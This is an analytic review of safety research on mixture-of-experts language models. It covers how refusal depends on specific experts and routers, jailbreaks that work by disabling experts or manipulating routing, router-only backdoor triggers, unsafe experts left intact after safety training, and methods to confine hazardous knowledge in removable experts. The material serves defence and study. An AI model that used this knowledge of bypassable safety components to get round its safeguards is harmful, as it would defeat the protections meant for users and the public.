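Mixtral has eight large experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small ones, so an expert in Mixtral is more likely to do several unrelated jobs. This difference can't explain why Lai and Siddiky disagree about Mixtral itself. The undamaged model refused 71 per cent of harmful requests in one study and 24 to 34 per cent in the other, so the two studies must have used considerably different prompts or definitions of refusal.

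How far refusal seems to depend on a few experts also varies with the layers studied. Siddiky found that routing was most selective in layers 8 to 15, but that the router weights with the most influence on predictions were in the final layers. Averaging over all layers would hide a few influential experts near the end.

Usage and influence are different measures. Suppose one expert processes a third of all tokens but changes the output very little. Another processes only the first word of each answer, where it decides between "Sure" and "Sorry". In a 200-word answer, the second expert would handle 0.5 per cent of the words, and a usage count would rank it near the bottom. Routing can therefore be spread widely while refusal depends on a few experts. (Anyone auditing a single expert faces the same choice of measure.)

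The interventions also differ. When someone disables an expert, the router normally sends its tokens to the next-best one, so the experiment measures the difference between the expert and its substitute. If either of two experts can produce refusals without the other, disabling one would change nothing, but disabling both could remove the refusals. Kompella and Mahajan instead strengthened a signal and showed that it can cause refusals, whereas Lai and colleagues tested whether the model needs certain experts to refuse.

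### Are dense models less concentrated?

Lai and colleagues present positional vulnerability as a weakness specific to MoE models. They tested jailbreaks on dense models but didn't disable any part of those models. Jailbreaks reduced refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, but the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters per token, which could make it harder to jailbreak.

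Research has found that refusal is concentrated in dense models too. Kompella and Mahajan note that earlier work, almost entirely on dense models in English, often found that a single direction in a model's internal activations could capture refusal. They cite *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). A single direction is a very concentrated representation, because a vector with thousands of entries has thousands of independent directions.

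Many parts of a model can contribute to a single direction. If 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the same direction, the total is 10, and removing ten of them reduces it only to 9.9. Refusal in a dense model could therefore lie along one direction and still persist after the loss of many neurons.

Studies of individual neurons allow a closer comparison of dense and MoE models. Meng and colleagues say that safety neurons typically make up 1 to 3 per cent of the neurons in a block, citing *GateBreaker* and an earlier study whose method was not specific to MoE models. If the share is about this size in both dense and MoE models, sparsity isn't the reason that few neurons matter.

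Sparsity might affect how easily a model loses many of its safety neurons at once. Suppose a layer has 1,000 safety neurons and 128 experts. If the neurons are spread evenly, each expert has about eight, and skipping one expert makes little difference. If four experts hold 250 each, a small change in routing could bypass all of them. A dense model has no router that could bypass its neurons, but someone with access to the weights could still disable them.

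These studies show that refusal in MoE models depends disproportionately on certain parts, but not that sparse design makes the dependence worse, because none of them made a direct comparison with dense models. That comparison would remove the same small fraction of feed-forward neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B and a dense Qwen3 model, using the same selection method and expert-sized groups for both. Researchers would then repeat the test with random groups.

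### Spreading safety across more experts

Sun and colleagues presented MESA at ICML 2026 as a way to make more experts responsible for safety. They first ranked experts by how often the model used them on 1,000 prompts, half about safety and half general. Test runs suggested that the experts most active on safety prompts had little left to gain from more training, while training rarely used experts damaged general ability. They therefore favoured experts in between, using the cost

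C(f) = 1 / [(f + α)(100 − f)²],

where f is an expert's rank as a percentile, with 0 for the most used and 100 for the least. The constant α controls how strongly the formula discourages choosing the most used experts. It is 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The cost is lowest at f = (100 − 2α)/3, which is about 27 for Qwen and 20 for DeepSeek. With Qwen's setting, the most used expert costs about twice the minimum and one at rank 90 about 20 times the minimum.

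An optimal transport calculation then balances these costs against how the model already uses its experts. Optimal transport finds the lowest-cost way to move quantities from one arrangement to another. Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and the routers together. The training moves routing for harmful requests towards the selected experts, while a penalty keeps the original routing for ordinary requests, much as the SafeMoE defence does to prevent routing drift.

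The first two rows below give the percentage of safe answers to two kinds of jailbreak. The others give accuracy on general tests.

| Test | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 43.4 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 97.7 |
| PAIR jailbreaks | 52.1 | 73.5 | 66.8 | 90.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.0 | 66.1 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 46.2 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
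| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.2 | 22.2 | 54.0 | 49.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1 | 53.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 |

Sun and colleagues claim to improve safety "without sacrificing general utility". That claim is fair for DeepSeek, but Qwen's scores fell by 6.2 points in programming and 4.5 in science. The science drop is nine questions out of 198, so it could be chance. Qwen's average across all six general tests in the paper fell by about 1.5 points.

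MESA's advantage over training the whole model varies. On DeepSeek, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced the mathematics score from 56.0 to 16.2, a loss that MESA avoided. On Qwen, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 94.4 on WildJailbreak and lost about one point of average capability. MESA was somewhat safer than GRPO on Qwen but slightly less capable.

Choosing suitable experts did not protect Qwen's other abilities unless training also preserved the original routing. When Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and routers without the routing targets, the model's mathematics score fell to 49.2.

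The MESA models also stayed safer than the originals in most tests where Sun and colleagues disabled the experts most active on safety prompts. An attack that manipulates routing never succeeded against the MESA version of DeepSeek or against two versions with ordinary whole-model training, so resisting that attack doesn't require deliberately spreading safety across experts.

About a quarter of PAIR jailbreaks still worked on DeepSeek after MESA. Sun and colleagues tested models of 16 and 30 billion parameters and acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. Because MESA trains only selected experts, some experts could remain unsafe even if the model scores well overall. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes this risk even when training updates every parameter.

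### Placing safety in shared experts

Meng and colleagues' defence, SEAL, gives the shared experts additional safety training instead. They attached small adapters to these experts, adding up to at most 0.25 per cent of a model's parameters, and trained the adapters on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Each cell in the table gives the figure before and after SEAL. The first three results columns show attack success rates, and capability is the average score on five general tests.

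| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

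SEAL lowered capability only slightly, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. A second version, SEAL++, discourages changes to neurons that already support safety. It lowered capability by up to 1.4 points, and attacks succeeded less often than with SEAL in some tests and more often in others.

The effect of training depended on which experts were trained. On Qwen1.5-MoE, SEAL++ reduced attack success on harmful requests from 27.5 to 13.1 per cent. Training three routed experts with about the same number of adjustable parameters reduced it only to 22.2 per cent, and training ten reduced it to 18.8 per cent. Training the shared experts and three routed experts together lowered attack success on plain harmful requests the most, to 8.2 per cent, but worked less well against jailbreaks than training the shared experts alone.

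SEAL makes refusal depend less on the router and more on the shared experts. In the original DeepSeek model, Meng and colleagues raised attack success to 74.2 per cent by disabling safety-related neurons in the routed experts, and to 60.3 per cent by disabling them in the shared experts. After SEAL, the same damage raised it to only 13.8 per cent for the routed experts and 21.1 per cent for the shared experts. The order also reversed in Qwen1.5-MoE. Both kinds of damage did far less harm than before, but anyone with the weights now knows that much of the added protection is in the shared experts.

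SEAL training made Qwen3.5 more vulnerable to the loss of safety-related neurons in its routed experts. When Meng and colleagues disabled these neurons, attack success on harmful requests was 5.9 per cent without SEAL and 13.2 per cent with it. On jailbreaks, it was 38.2 per cent without SEAL and 49.1 per cent with it. They suggest that most of this model's safety lies in its routed experts, and that its shared expert, with only 512 neurons per layer, is too small to compensate when those neurons are disabled. They also suspect that SEAL disrupted how the routed experts supported refusal, though they didn't test this separately.

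Harmful fine-tuning remains a serious weakness of SEAL. After an attacker trained the protected models on 300 harmful examples, they complied with 47 to 87 per cent of harmful requests. SEAL also can't protect MoE models without shared experts, which include Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in which Lai and colleagues disabled 12 experts.

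## Unsafe experts that remain after safety training

Safety training rewards the whole model's answers, so it can succeed without correcting every expert. Kim and colleagues found that retraining the routers in composed models left a poisoned mathematics expert's blocks intact. A jointly trained model could likewise still contain unsafe experts after safety training, even if nobody poisoned it.

*RASA* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "alignment shortcut" in which the training loss falls because the router sends harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while the experts behind the harmful answers keep their old parameters. The model then does well on safety tests, but a prompt that activates the uncorrected experts could produce harmful answers again.

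### A lower loss with an unchanged expert

Suppose a layer has two experts, U (unsafe) and S (safe), and runs both. Let d again be the model's score for starting its answer with "Sure" minus its score for "Sorry". Expert U alone would make d equal to +6, and expert S alone would make it −4. If the router gives U the weight w, then

d = 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4.

Safety training rewards the word "Sorry", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability. Training can lower the loss by changing w or U.

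| | Weight of U | U alone | d | Probability of "Sorry" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | +6 | +4 | 2% | 4.02 |
| Router changed | 0.1 | +6 | −3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Expert U changed | 0.8 | −2.75 | −3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Both changes give the same loss and answers, so testing with these prompts can't distinguish them. If a new jailbreak pushes U's weight back to 0.8, the model with the changed router writes "Sure" 98 per cent of the time, while the model with the changed expert still does so only 5 per cent of the time.

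Rerouting also slows any later correction of U. The training signal that reaches U's output is proportional to U's weight times the probability of "Sure". That product falls from 0.79 before training to 0.005 after the router has changed, a factor of about 170. With top-k routing, an expert that the router doesn't select receives no correction. In practice the router and the experts change together, so training would probably partly correct U before the router moved away from it.

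### Restoring the original routing

Liang and colleagues looked for the shortcut mainly in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *OLMOE*). They fine-tuned all its parameters to refuse three published jailbreaks, FlipAttack, DeepInception and Persuasion. They then recorded which experts the original model had used while reading each jailbreak, and forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while reading it. When the fine-tuned model wrote its answer, its own routers chose the experts again.

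The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless. The last two columns are for RASA, the repair method that Liang and colleagues propose.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

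The fully fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points with the old routing. Mixtral-8x7B lost about 40 points in a similar test. Liang and colleagues conclude that the fully fine-tuned model's safety depends causally on its changed routing.

The improvement depends partly on the new routing. On DeepInception, full fine-tuning raised the score by 90 points, and 44 of those remained when the old routing was restored. On Persuasion, 31 of 76 points remained, and on FlipAttack, 14 of 52. Liang and colleagues accept that full fine-tuning repaired some experts. The model also kept using the experts they suspected of causing harm, though 15 to 18 per cent less often than before, whereas the router in the two-expert example cut U's weight by seven eighths.

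The test also disturbs the two models unequally. Full fine-tuning had changed OLMoE's routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, by Kim, Song and colleagues' measure of drift, so restoring the old routing was a much larger change for the fully fine-tuned model. Its experts had adapted to different inputs and might have worked badly together under the old routing even if each had become safe. A useful control would have changed the routing arbitrarily by the same amount. If safety had fallen just as far, the result would point to general fragility to routing changes rather than to remaining unsafe experts.

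A bigger problem is that the fully fine-tuned model is a poor example of safety training. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original OLMoE refused 17 per cent. After full fine-tuning, it refused 72 to 100 per cent, depending on the jailbreak used in training. In one version, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62 per cent to about 1 per cent. Developers usually mix ordinary requests into safety training to prevent this kind of collapse, and nobody has shown that more careful training leaves the same shortcut.

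Because of the collapse, the results also don't bear out one of the paper's predictions, that shortcut training leaves a model open to unfamiliar jailbreaks. After full fine-tuning on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE refused nearly everything, so it gave harmless answers to 100 per cent of DeepInception prompts and 98 per cent of Persuasion prompts. After RASA training on FlipAttack alone, the figures were 18 and 20 per cent.

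Liang and colleagues found better evidence of hidden danger with a stronger attack, which they designed with full access to the model and knowledge of the repair. It succeeded 85 per cent of the time against the original OLMoE, 60 per cent against the fully fine-tuned version and 12 per cent against the RASA version. The fully fine-tuned model had resisted three other jailbreaks almost perfectly, so a near-perfect safety score on some attacks doesn't guarantee safety against others. This result comes from one attack on one small model, and it doesn't show that the remaining harm was in particular experts.

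### The repair

RASA starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plainly and one as a jailbreak. Liang and colleagues keep a pair only if the model refuses the plain version and complies with the jailbreak. For each expert they calculate

Δ = P(active | jailbreak) − P(active | plain request).

An expert that is active on 30 per cent of the jailbreaks and 10 per cent of the plain requests has a Δ of 20 percentage points. The method selects the experts with the highest Δ, about 10 to 15 per cent of the total. Liang and colleagues call these experts safety-critical, but "suspect" is a better word, because a high Δ marks an expert that is more active when refusal fails. SAFEx, by contrast, looked for experts that the model needs in order to refuse.

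The repair then alternates between two kinds of training for three rounds. In one, Liang and colleagues train the suspect experts to refuse the jailbreaks while freezing the routers and all the other experts. Because the routers' weights can't change, the suspect experts must change for the loss to fall. Routing in later layers can still shift a little, because the altered experts pass on different vectors. In the other, they freeze the experts and train the routers to route each jailbreak like the plain request it disguises.

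The table gives the results for OLMoE. The first three columns are percentages of harmless answers, and the last is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Jailbreaks used in training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| FlipAttack | 100 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepInception | 38 | 100 | 16 | 12 |
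| Persuasion | 39 | 58 | 100 | 24 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24 |

Training on all three jailbreaks also raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores from 4, 4 and 9 per cent to 100 per cent on each. Its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5 to 24 per cent. General ability changed little in either model. The OLMoE scores were slightly lower, at 93 to 96 per cent, when Liang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge.

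Protection against one jailbreak carried over poorly to the others. Qwen trained only on Persuasion scored 0 on FlipAttack and 6 per cent on DeepInception. Liang and colleagues explain this by comparing the suspect experts for each attack. If each attack has 128 suspects among OLMoE's 1,024 experts, the reported overlaps mean that any two attacks share about 60 to 70, compared with 16 by chance. Nearly half of the experts that matter for a new attack would then not be among the suspects for the old one.

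RASA did better on new requests than on new kinds of attack. After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE scored 87 to 99 per cent on a separate set of harmful requests disguised in the same three ways. A modified version of RASA reached only 45 to 55 per cent against attackers that adapt over a long conversation.

Meng and colleagues argue that repairing any routed expert helps only on tokens that the router still sends to it. An attacker could bypass the repaired experts, much as the shortcut bypasses the unsafe ones. RASA's router training is meant to prevent this, and the attack that attempted it succeeded 12 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues prefer to put safety in shared experts. They report that adding their method to a router-level defence cut attack success to 4.8 per cent, less than a fifth of the rate with the router-level defence alone. But this method can't be used on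 the models in the RASA study, because none of them has shared experts.

### Whether the choice of experts mattered

Liang and colleagues give two tests as proof that they repaired the right experts. Copying the repaired experts into the original OLMoE raised its score from 10 to 74 per cent. Restoring the suspect experts' old values in the fully repaired model cut its score from 100 to 31 per cent, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts cut it only to 92 per cent.

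The comparison with random experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because RASA trains only the experts it selects. Restoring the earlier weights of those experts undoes most of what the experts learned. Most randomly chosen experts had never changed, so restoring their weights had no effect. A fair test would have compared restoring the most suspect half of the trained experts with restoring a random half.

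The copying test is more informative, though it suggests that RASA's safety depends partly on routing too. The repaired experts scored 74 per cent when the original routers were used throughout. In the earlier test, which used the old routing only while the model read the prompt, RASA kept 94 to 96 per cent. RASA's retrained routers may therefore contribute more to safety while the model writes its answer than the earlier test could measure.

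Liang and colleagues also ran a control that is harder for them to explain, in which they applied the same training procedure to an equal number of randomly chosen experts. In both OLMoE and Qwen, training random experts worked as well as training the suspect ones on the jailbreak used in training, and far better on other jailbreaks. OLMoE with random experts trained on FlipAttack scored 96 per cent on DeepInception and 84 per cent on Persuasion. Training random experts also raised refusals of harmless requests by 22 to 72 percentage points compared with RASA, and lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 31 points.

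Liang and colleagues call this result "additional evidence for the alignment shortcut hypothesis". They argue that training arbitrary experts can't have repaired the harmful ones, so the safety must have come from disturbed routing. They didn't test this by restoring the original routing in the model with random experts, although they had used that test on full fine-tuning.

Their other results make the routing explanation less likely. When they trained only OLMoE's routers, to copy the routing of refused requests, the model scored 18 per cent on FlipAttack and 8 per cent on DeepInception, both lower than before any training. Hashemzadeh and colleagues got safe answers by training only the routers, but they trained them directly on examples of safe answers.

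A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a change in routing, is that almost any group of experts can learn to refuse. For each token, OLMoE runs eight of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, or 128 in total. If one expert in eight has had refusal training and routing is even, a typical token passes through about 16 trained experts. Together, they may make "Sorry" likely enough to outweigh the effect of the suspect experts. The trained experts also process harmless text, which would explain why the model refuses so many harmless requests.

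The control therefore weakens the claim that a model becomes safe only when training corrects particular experts, but it adds to the more basic worry about hidden unsafe parts. If Liang and colleagues drew the random experts once, about seven in eight of the suspect experts had no refusal training, and the model still scored almost perfectly on the targeted jailbreak.

RASA's selection is also broader than "targeted" suggests. The method chooses suspect experts again for each batch of training prompts, and over the whole of OLMoE's training it chose between 234 and 265 different experts, with 86 to 96 per cent of them in the first four layers. Those layers contain 256 experts, so RASA trained at least 79 per cent of them. Ranking the experts by their average Δ across all batches instead spreads the top 128 almost evenly over the model's 16 layers. A different attribution method picked roughly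 94 to 102 of the same 128 experts, compared with 16 expected by chance, so the ranking isn't pure noise. But the benefit could come from training early layers in general. A control that trained random experts within those layers would test this.

### Harmful parts in dense models after training

Liang and colleagues describe the shortcut as one of several "failure modes absent in dense models", but something similar does happen in dense models, although without a router. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small dense model from 2019. They found vectors in its feed-forward blocks that made toxic words more likely, then used preference training to reduce the average toxicity score of its text from 0.453 to 0.208.

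After training, the toxic vectors had hardly changed, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes across the layers had moved the model's internal activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors, and Lee and colleagues could easily bring the toxic behaviour back.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that this account explains only part of the improvement. In several models that had not yet been trained with DPO, researchers set the activity of the toxic neurons to its level after training and changed nothing else. This produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from elsewhere in the network.

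Dense models, like sparse ones, can therefore contain intact harmful parts. A router makes these parts easier to skip entirely, since it can give an expert a weight of exactly zero. It also makes them easier to look for, because researchers can restore an old routing decision, as Liang and colleagues did, which isn't possible in a dense model.

### A harmful router with unchanged experts

Routing can make a model less safe as well as safer. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) changed which experts were active while a model was running, without any training. This raised safety by up to 20 per cent in some tests and lowered it by 41 per cent in others. The gains may depend heavily on the test, since the same technique improved scores by only 2 to 4 points when Liang and colleagues tried it against their three jailbreaks.

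The ICML 2026 workshop paper *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* isolates the router more completely. The researchers retrained only OLMoE's routers to make the model respond to a trigger, and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. In each layer, they then blocked the expert that the trigger made more active. Blocking these 16 experts, 1.6 per cent of the total, cut the triggered behaviour from about 99.8 per cent to about 23 per cent.

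Blocking comparable experts as a placebo had little effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the fall. A single expert in layer 2 accounted for most of it. The model still gave the target answer 23 per cent of the time, but this may reflect guessing rather than partial survival of the harmful route. If the task offered four possible answers, random guessing would give the target answer 25 per cent of the time.

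Blocking the layer-2 expert stopped most of the bad behaviour, even though that expert's parameters were the same as in the clean model. In OLMoE without contaminated training, the trigger already tended to activate the same route, but the route didn't determine the answer. Retraining the routers gave this existing routing tendency a new effect on the output.

A router can therefore be the harmful component while every expert is unchanged. Comparing each expert with a trusted copy would reveal no difference, and testing the experts one at a time would also miss the fault. OLMoE's routers have about 2.1 million parameters in total (2,048 for each of 64 experts in each of 16 layers), or 0.03 per cent of the model. In a composed model, contaminated router training data could make the finished model harmful even if every supplier had delivered a safe expert.

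Small changes to routers also have legitimate uses. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), researchers trained only the router in a model's last layer to favour experts that made fewer errors on difficult tokens.

Other faults involve both the experts and the routing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* that a backdoor can be tied to particular experts while the model stays accurate on clean inputs. Retraining or replacing the routers might not remove such a backdoor. In the pseudo-alignment experiment, by contrast, restoring the original routers would remove the fault completely, because nothing else in the model had changed.

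## Confining dangerous knowledge to experts that can be removed

In an ordinary MoE model, nobody chooses which parameters will store dangerous knowledge, so researchers have to search for them afterwards. Several groups have instead tried to choose the parameters in advance, so that a developer can delete them or switch them off for most users. Unlike refusal training, this is meant to make the knowledge itself inaccessible.

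Developers don't always want to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because vaccine researchers need virology and network defenders need to understand attacks. If separate experts contained that knowledge, a developer could give a vetted laboratory the whole model and everyone else a version without those experts.

### Adding experts to a finished model

In October 2026, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory described a method called REX in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They applied it to three finished MoE models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

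They begin by adding eight experts to every layer. Qwen3.5 already has 256 routed experts in each of its 40 layers. The new experts are copies of existing ones. To choose which to copy, the team measures how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general web text, and picks the eight with the largest difference. An expert selected for 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 3 per cent of general ones has a difference of 9 points. The team then weakens the eight originals, because at full strength they would compete with their copies for hazardous text. For biology, Qwen's originals are reduced to half strength. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

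Next, the team trains the enlarged model on a mixture of hazardous and general text. For Qwen, this is 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text. Training normally computes an adjustment, or gradient, for every parameter. REX masks some of these adjustments so that hazardous text changes only the added experts, while general text changes only the original ones. Both kinds of text train the routers, but attention, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. The team also bars the added experts from processing general text during this stage, so the original experts must process it without them.

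Two penalties separate the routing further. If z is the average share of the routing weight that the added experts receive on hazardous text, the first penalty for Qwen is

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z).

At z = 0.60 the penalty is 0.9, and it disappears once z reaches 0.75. A matching term penalises the added experts for receiving more than 2 per cent of the weight on general text. The second penalty keeps the added experts' router scores on general text below those of the eight highest-scoring original experts, so that top-8 routing leaves the added ones out. In the three models, training raised the added experts' share of the weight on hazardous biology from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent.

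The team then removes the added experts and lightly applies an existing method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), to remove hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model. RMU trains a few early layers so that hazardous text pushes the model's internal activations in a fixed random direction, while general text produces roughly its usual activations. The team then reattaches the added experts, fine-tunes the full model on ordinary instructions, and removes the experts again before release. The developer keeps the full version for authorised users.

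### Scores before and after removal

The main test is WMDP-Bio, which has four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so guessing scores 25 per cent. MMLU measures general knowledge. The table gives accuracy before the final round of fine-tuning.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, added experts removed, no cleaning | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
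| WMDP-Bio, cleaning alone on the original model | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| WMDP-Bio, REX (removal and cleaning) | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| WMDP-Bio, separately tuned RMU | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, original model | 82.4 | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| MMLU, REX | 77.2 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| MMLU, separately tuned RMU | 82.4 | 84.3 | 70.0 |

REX brought all three models within 9 points of random guessing. It removed more dangerous knowledge than the separately tuned RMU did on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but less on Gemma 4, and all three models lost more general knowledge with REX than with RMU. Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The abstract gives a change of less than 3 points, but that figure compares the finished model with and without its added experts.

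Most of that loss is in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline. Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent in those subjects and from 81.7 to 79.0 per cent in the others, so someone using the public model to study medicine would notice the difference.

The Shanghai team also applied REX to cybersecurity. Qwen's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 57.6 to 28.2, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points. On Gemma, removing cybersecurity knowledge cut accuracy in school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6. Fine-tuning later raised it to 69.9, but the initial drop doesn't fit the claim that general capability stays "largely unchanged".

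A control with random experts shows that the biology result isn't just general damage. Before any cleaning, removing the added experts lowered Intern-S2's WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at an average of 78.9 over five draws, and the MMLU scores were almost the same in both cases.

### Knowledge left in the other parameters

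REX needs the cleaning step because most of the hazardous knowledge remains after the added experts are removed. Without cleaning, Qwen keeps 65 per cent of its original margin over guessing on WMDP-Bio, Intern-S2 67 per cent and Gemma 84 per cent. This remaining margin comes entirely from parameters that the public model retains. Cleaning accounts for 30.5 points of Qwen's total fall of 50.8.

Some of this leakage is unavoidable when the method starts with a finished model. The attention parts and shared experts learned from hazardous text during pre-training, and REX freezes them while it trains the added experts. The original routed experts also keep much of what they learned. At this stage, REX relies on training with general text to make that knowledge fade and doesn't erase it directly.

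The team argues that the added experts store the knowledge, because reattaching them to the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8. But before cleaning, removing the same experts lowered the score only from 81.8 to 62.9. Both results make sense if the model stores the knowledge in both the added experts and the remaining parameters. Cleaning would then block the store in the remaining parameters, and reattaching the added experts would let the model bypass that block when it processes hazardous text.

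The training settings support this reading. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen with biology, the team set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so those experts remained copies of the originals with a little random noise and learned nothing from the hazardous text. The separation in Qwen came from weakening the originals, training them on general text and redirecting the routers. "Relocation" is a misleading name for this, because the knowledge was first copied and then only partly removed from the original experts.

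### Fine-tuning after removal

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a low score at release isn't enough. The Shanghai team fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table gives the WMDP-Bio scores after this fine-tuning.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
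| Separately tuned RMU | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| REX, added experts removed before fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, added experts removed after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

RMU's effect almost disappeared on two of the models. REX did much better, and the team claims that only REX keeps the hazardous knowledge removed after later fine-tuning. They cite the scores in the last row, where the developer fine-tunes with the added experts attached and removes them at the end. The team's explanation is that the router sends hazardous material to those experts during fine-tuning, so removing the experts also removes the resulting changes.

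Members of the public can't do this, because the model they download doesn't contain the added experts. The third row is closer to their situation. In that row, Qwen and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to the scores they had before cleaning (62.9 and 64.3), which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning undid the cleaning and left only the effect of removing the experts. The rebound was smaller for cybersecurity, where Qwen rose from 28.2 to 35.9.

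The team doesn't report any fine-tuning on hazardous biology itself, which is what an attacker would try first. Fine-tuning on instructions with no life-science content restored 30 points on Qwen, so relevant material would probably work faster. They also used a single random seed for each training run, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Separating knowledge during pre-training

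Confining knowledge should be easier before a model has learned it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters, which the researchers then set to zero.

They also ran the relearning test that REX lacks, fine-tuning the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model on the subject. This took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. Models trained on data without biology needed 85 to 92 million, so removing the reserved parameters was about as durable as leaving biology out of the training data. The method needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

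In a related experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish children's stories and measured leakage, or how much the parameters outside the reserved part learned from unlabelled Spanish text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is thousands of times smaller than current commercial models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea further at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, puts one large feed-forward block in each layer, which always runs, and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. GRAM has no router, so it isn't strictly an MoE model. The output of a layer's blocks is

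E_core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h),

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Whoever runs the model sets these switches, and they stay the same for every token.

During training, every batch of text has a subject label. A virology batch passes through both the core block and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the shared parameters only with a certain probability, which was one half in the main experiment. This deliberately lets some virology knowledge into the shared parameters. A higher probability makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge when the module is off. General text always updates the shared parameters. On one general batch in five, training also switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

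### How close modules come to data filtering

Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with data filtering, in which a developer trains a separate model for each set of permitted subjects. They express each result as a compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and reaches a certain prediction error on virology after 6,000. Another model that finishes training with the same error has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones.

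In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on permitted topics and filtering scored 0.96. With its module switched off, one GRAM model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. A model can predict much of any story from its general knowledge of English, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61 per cent of the specialist knowledge remains.

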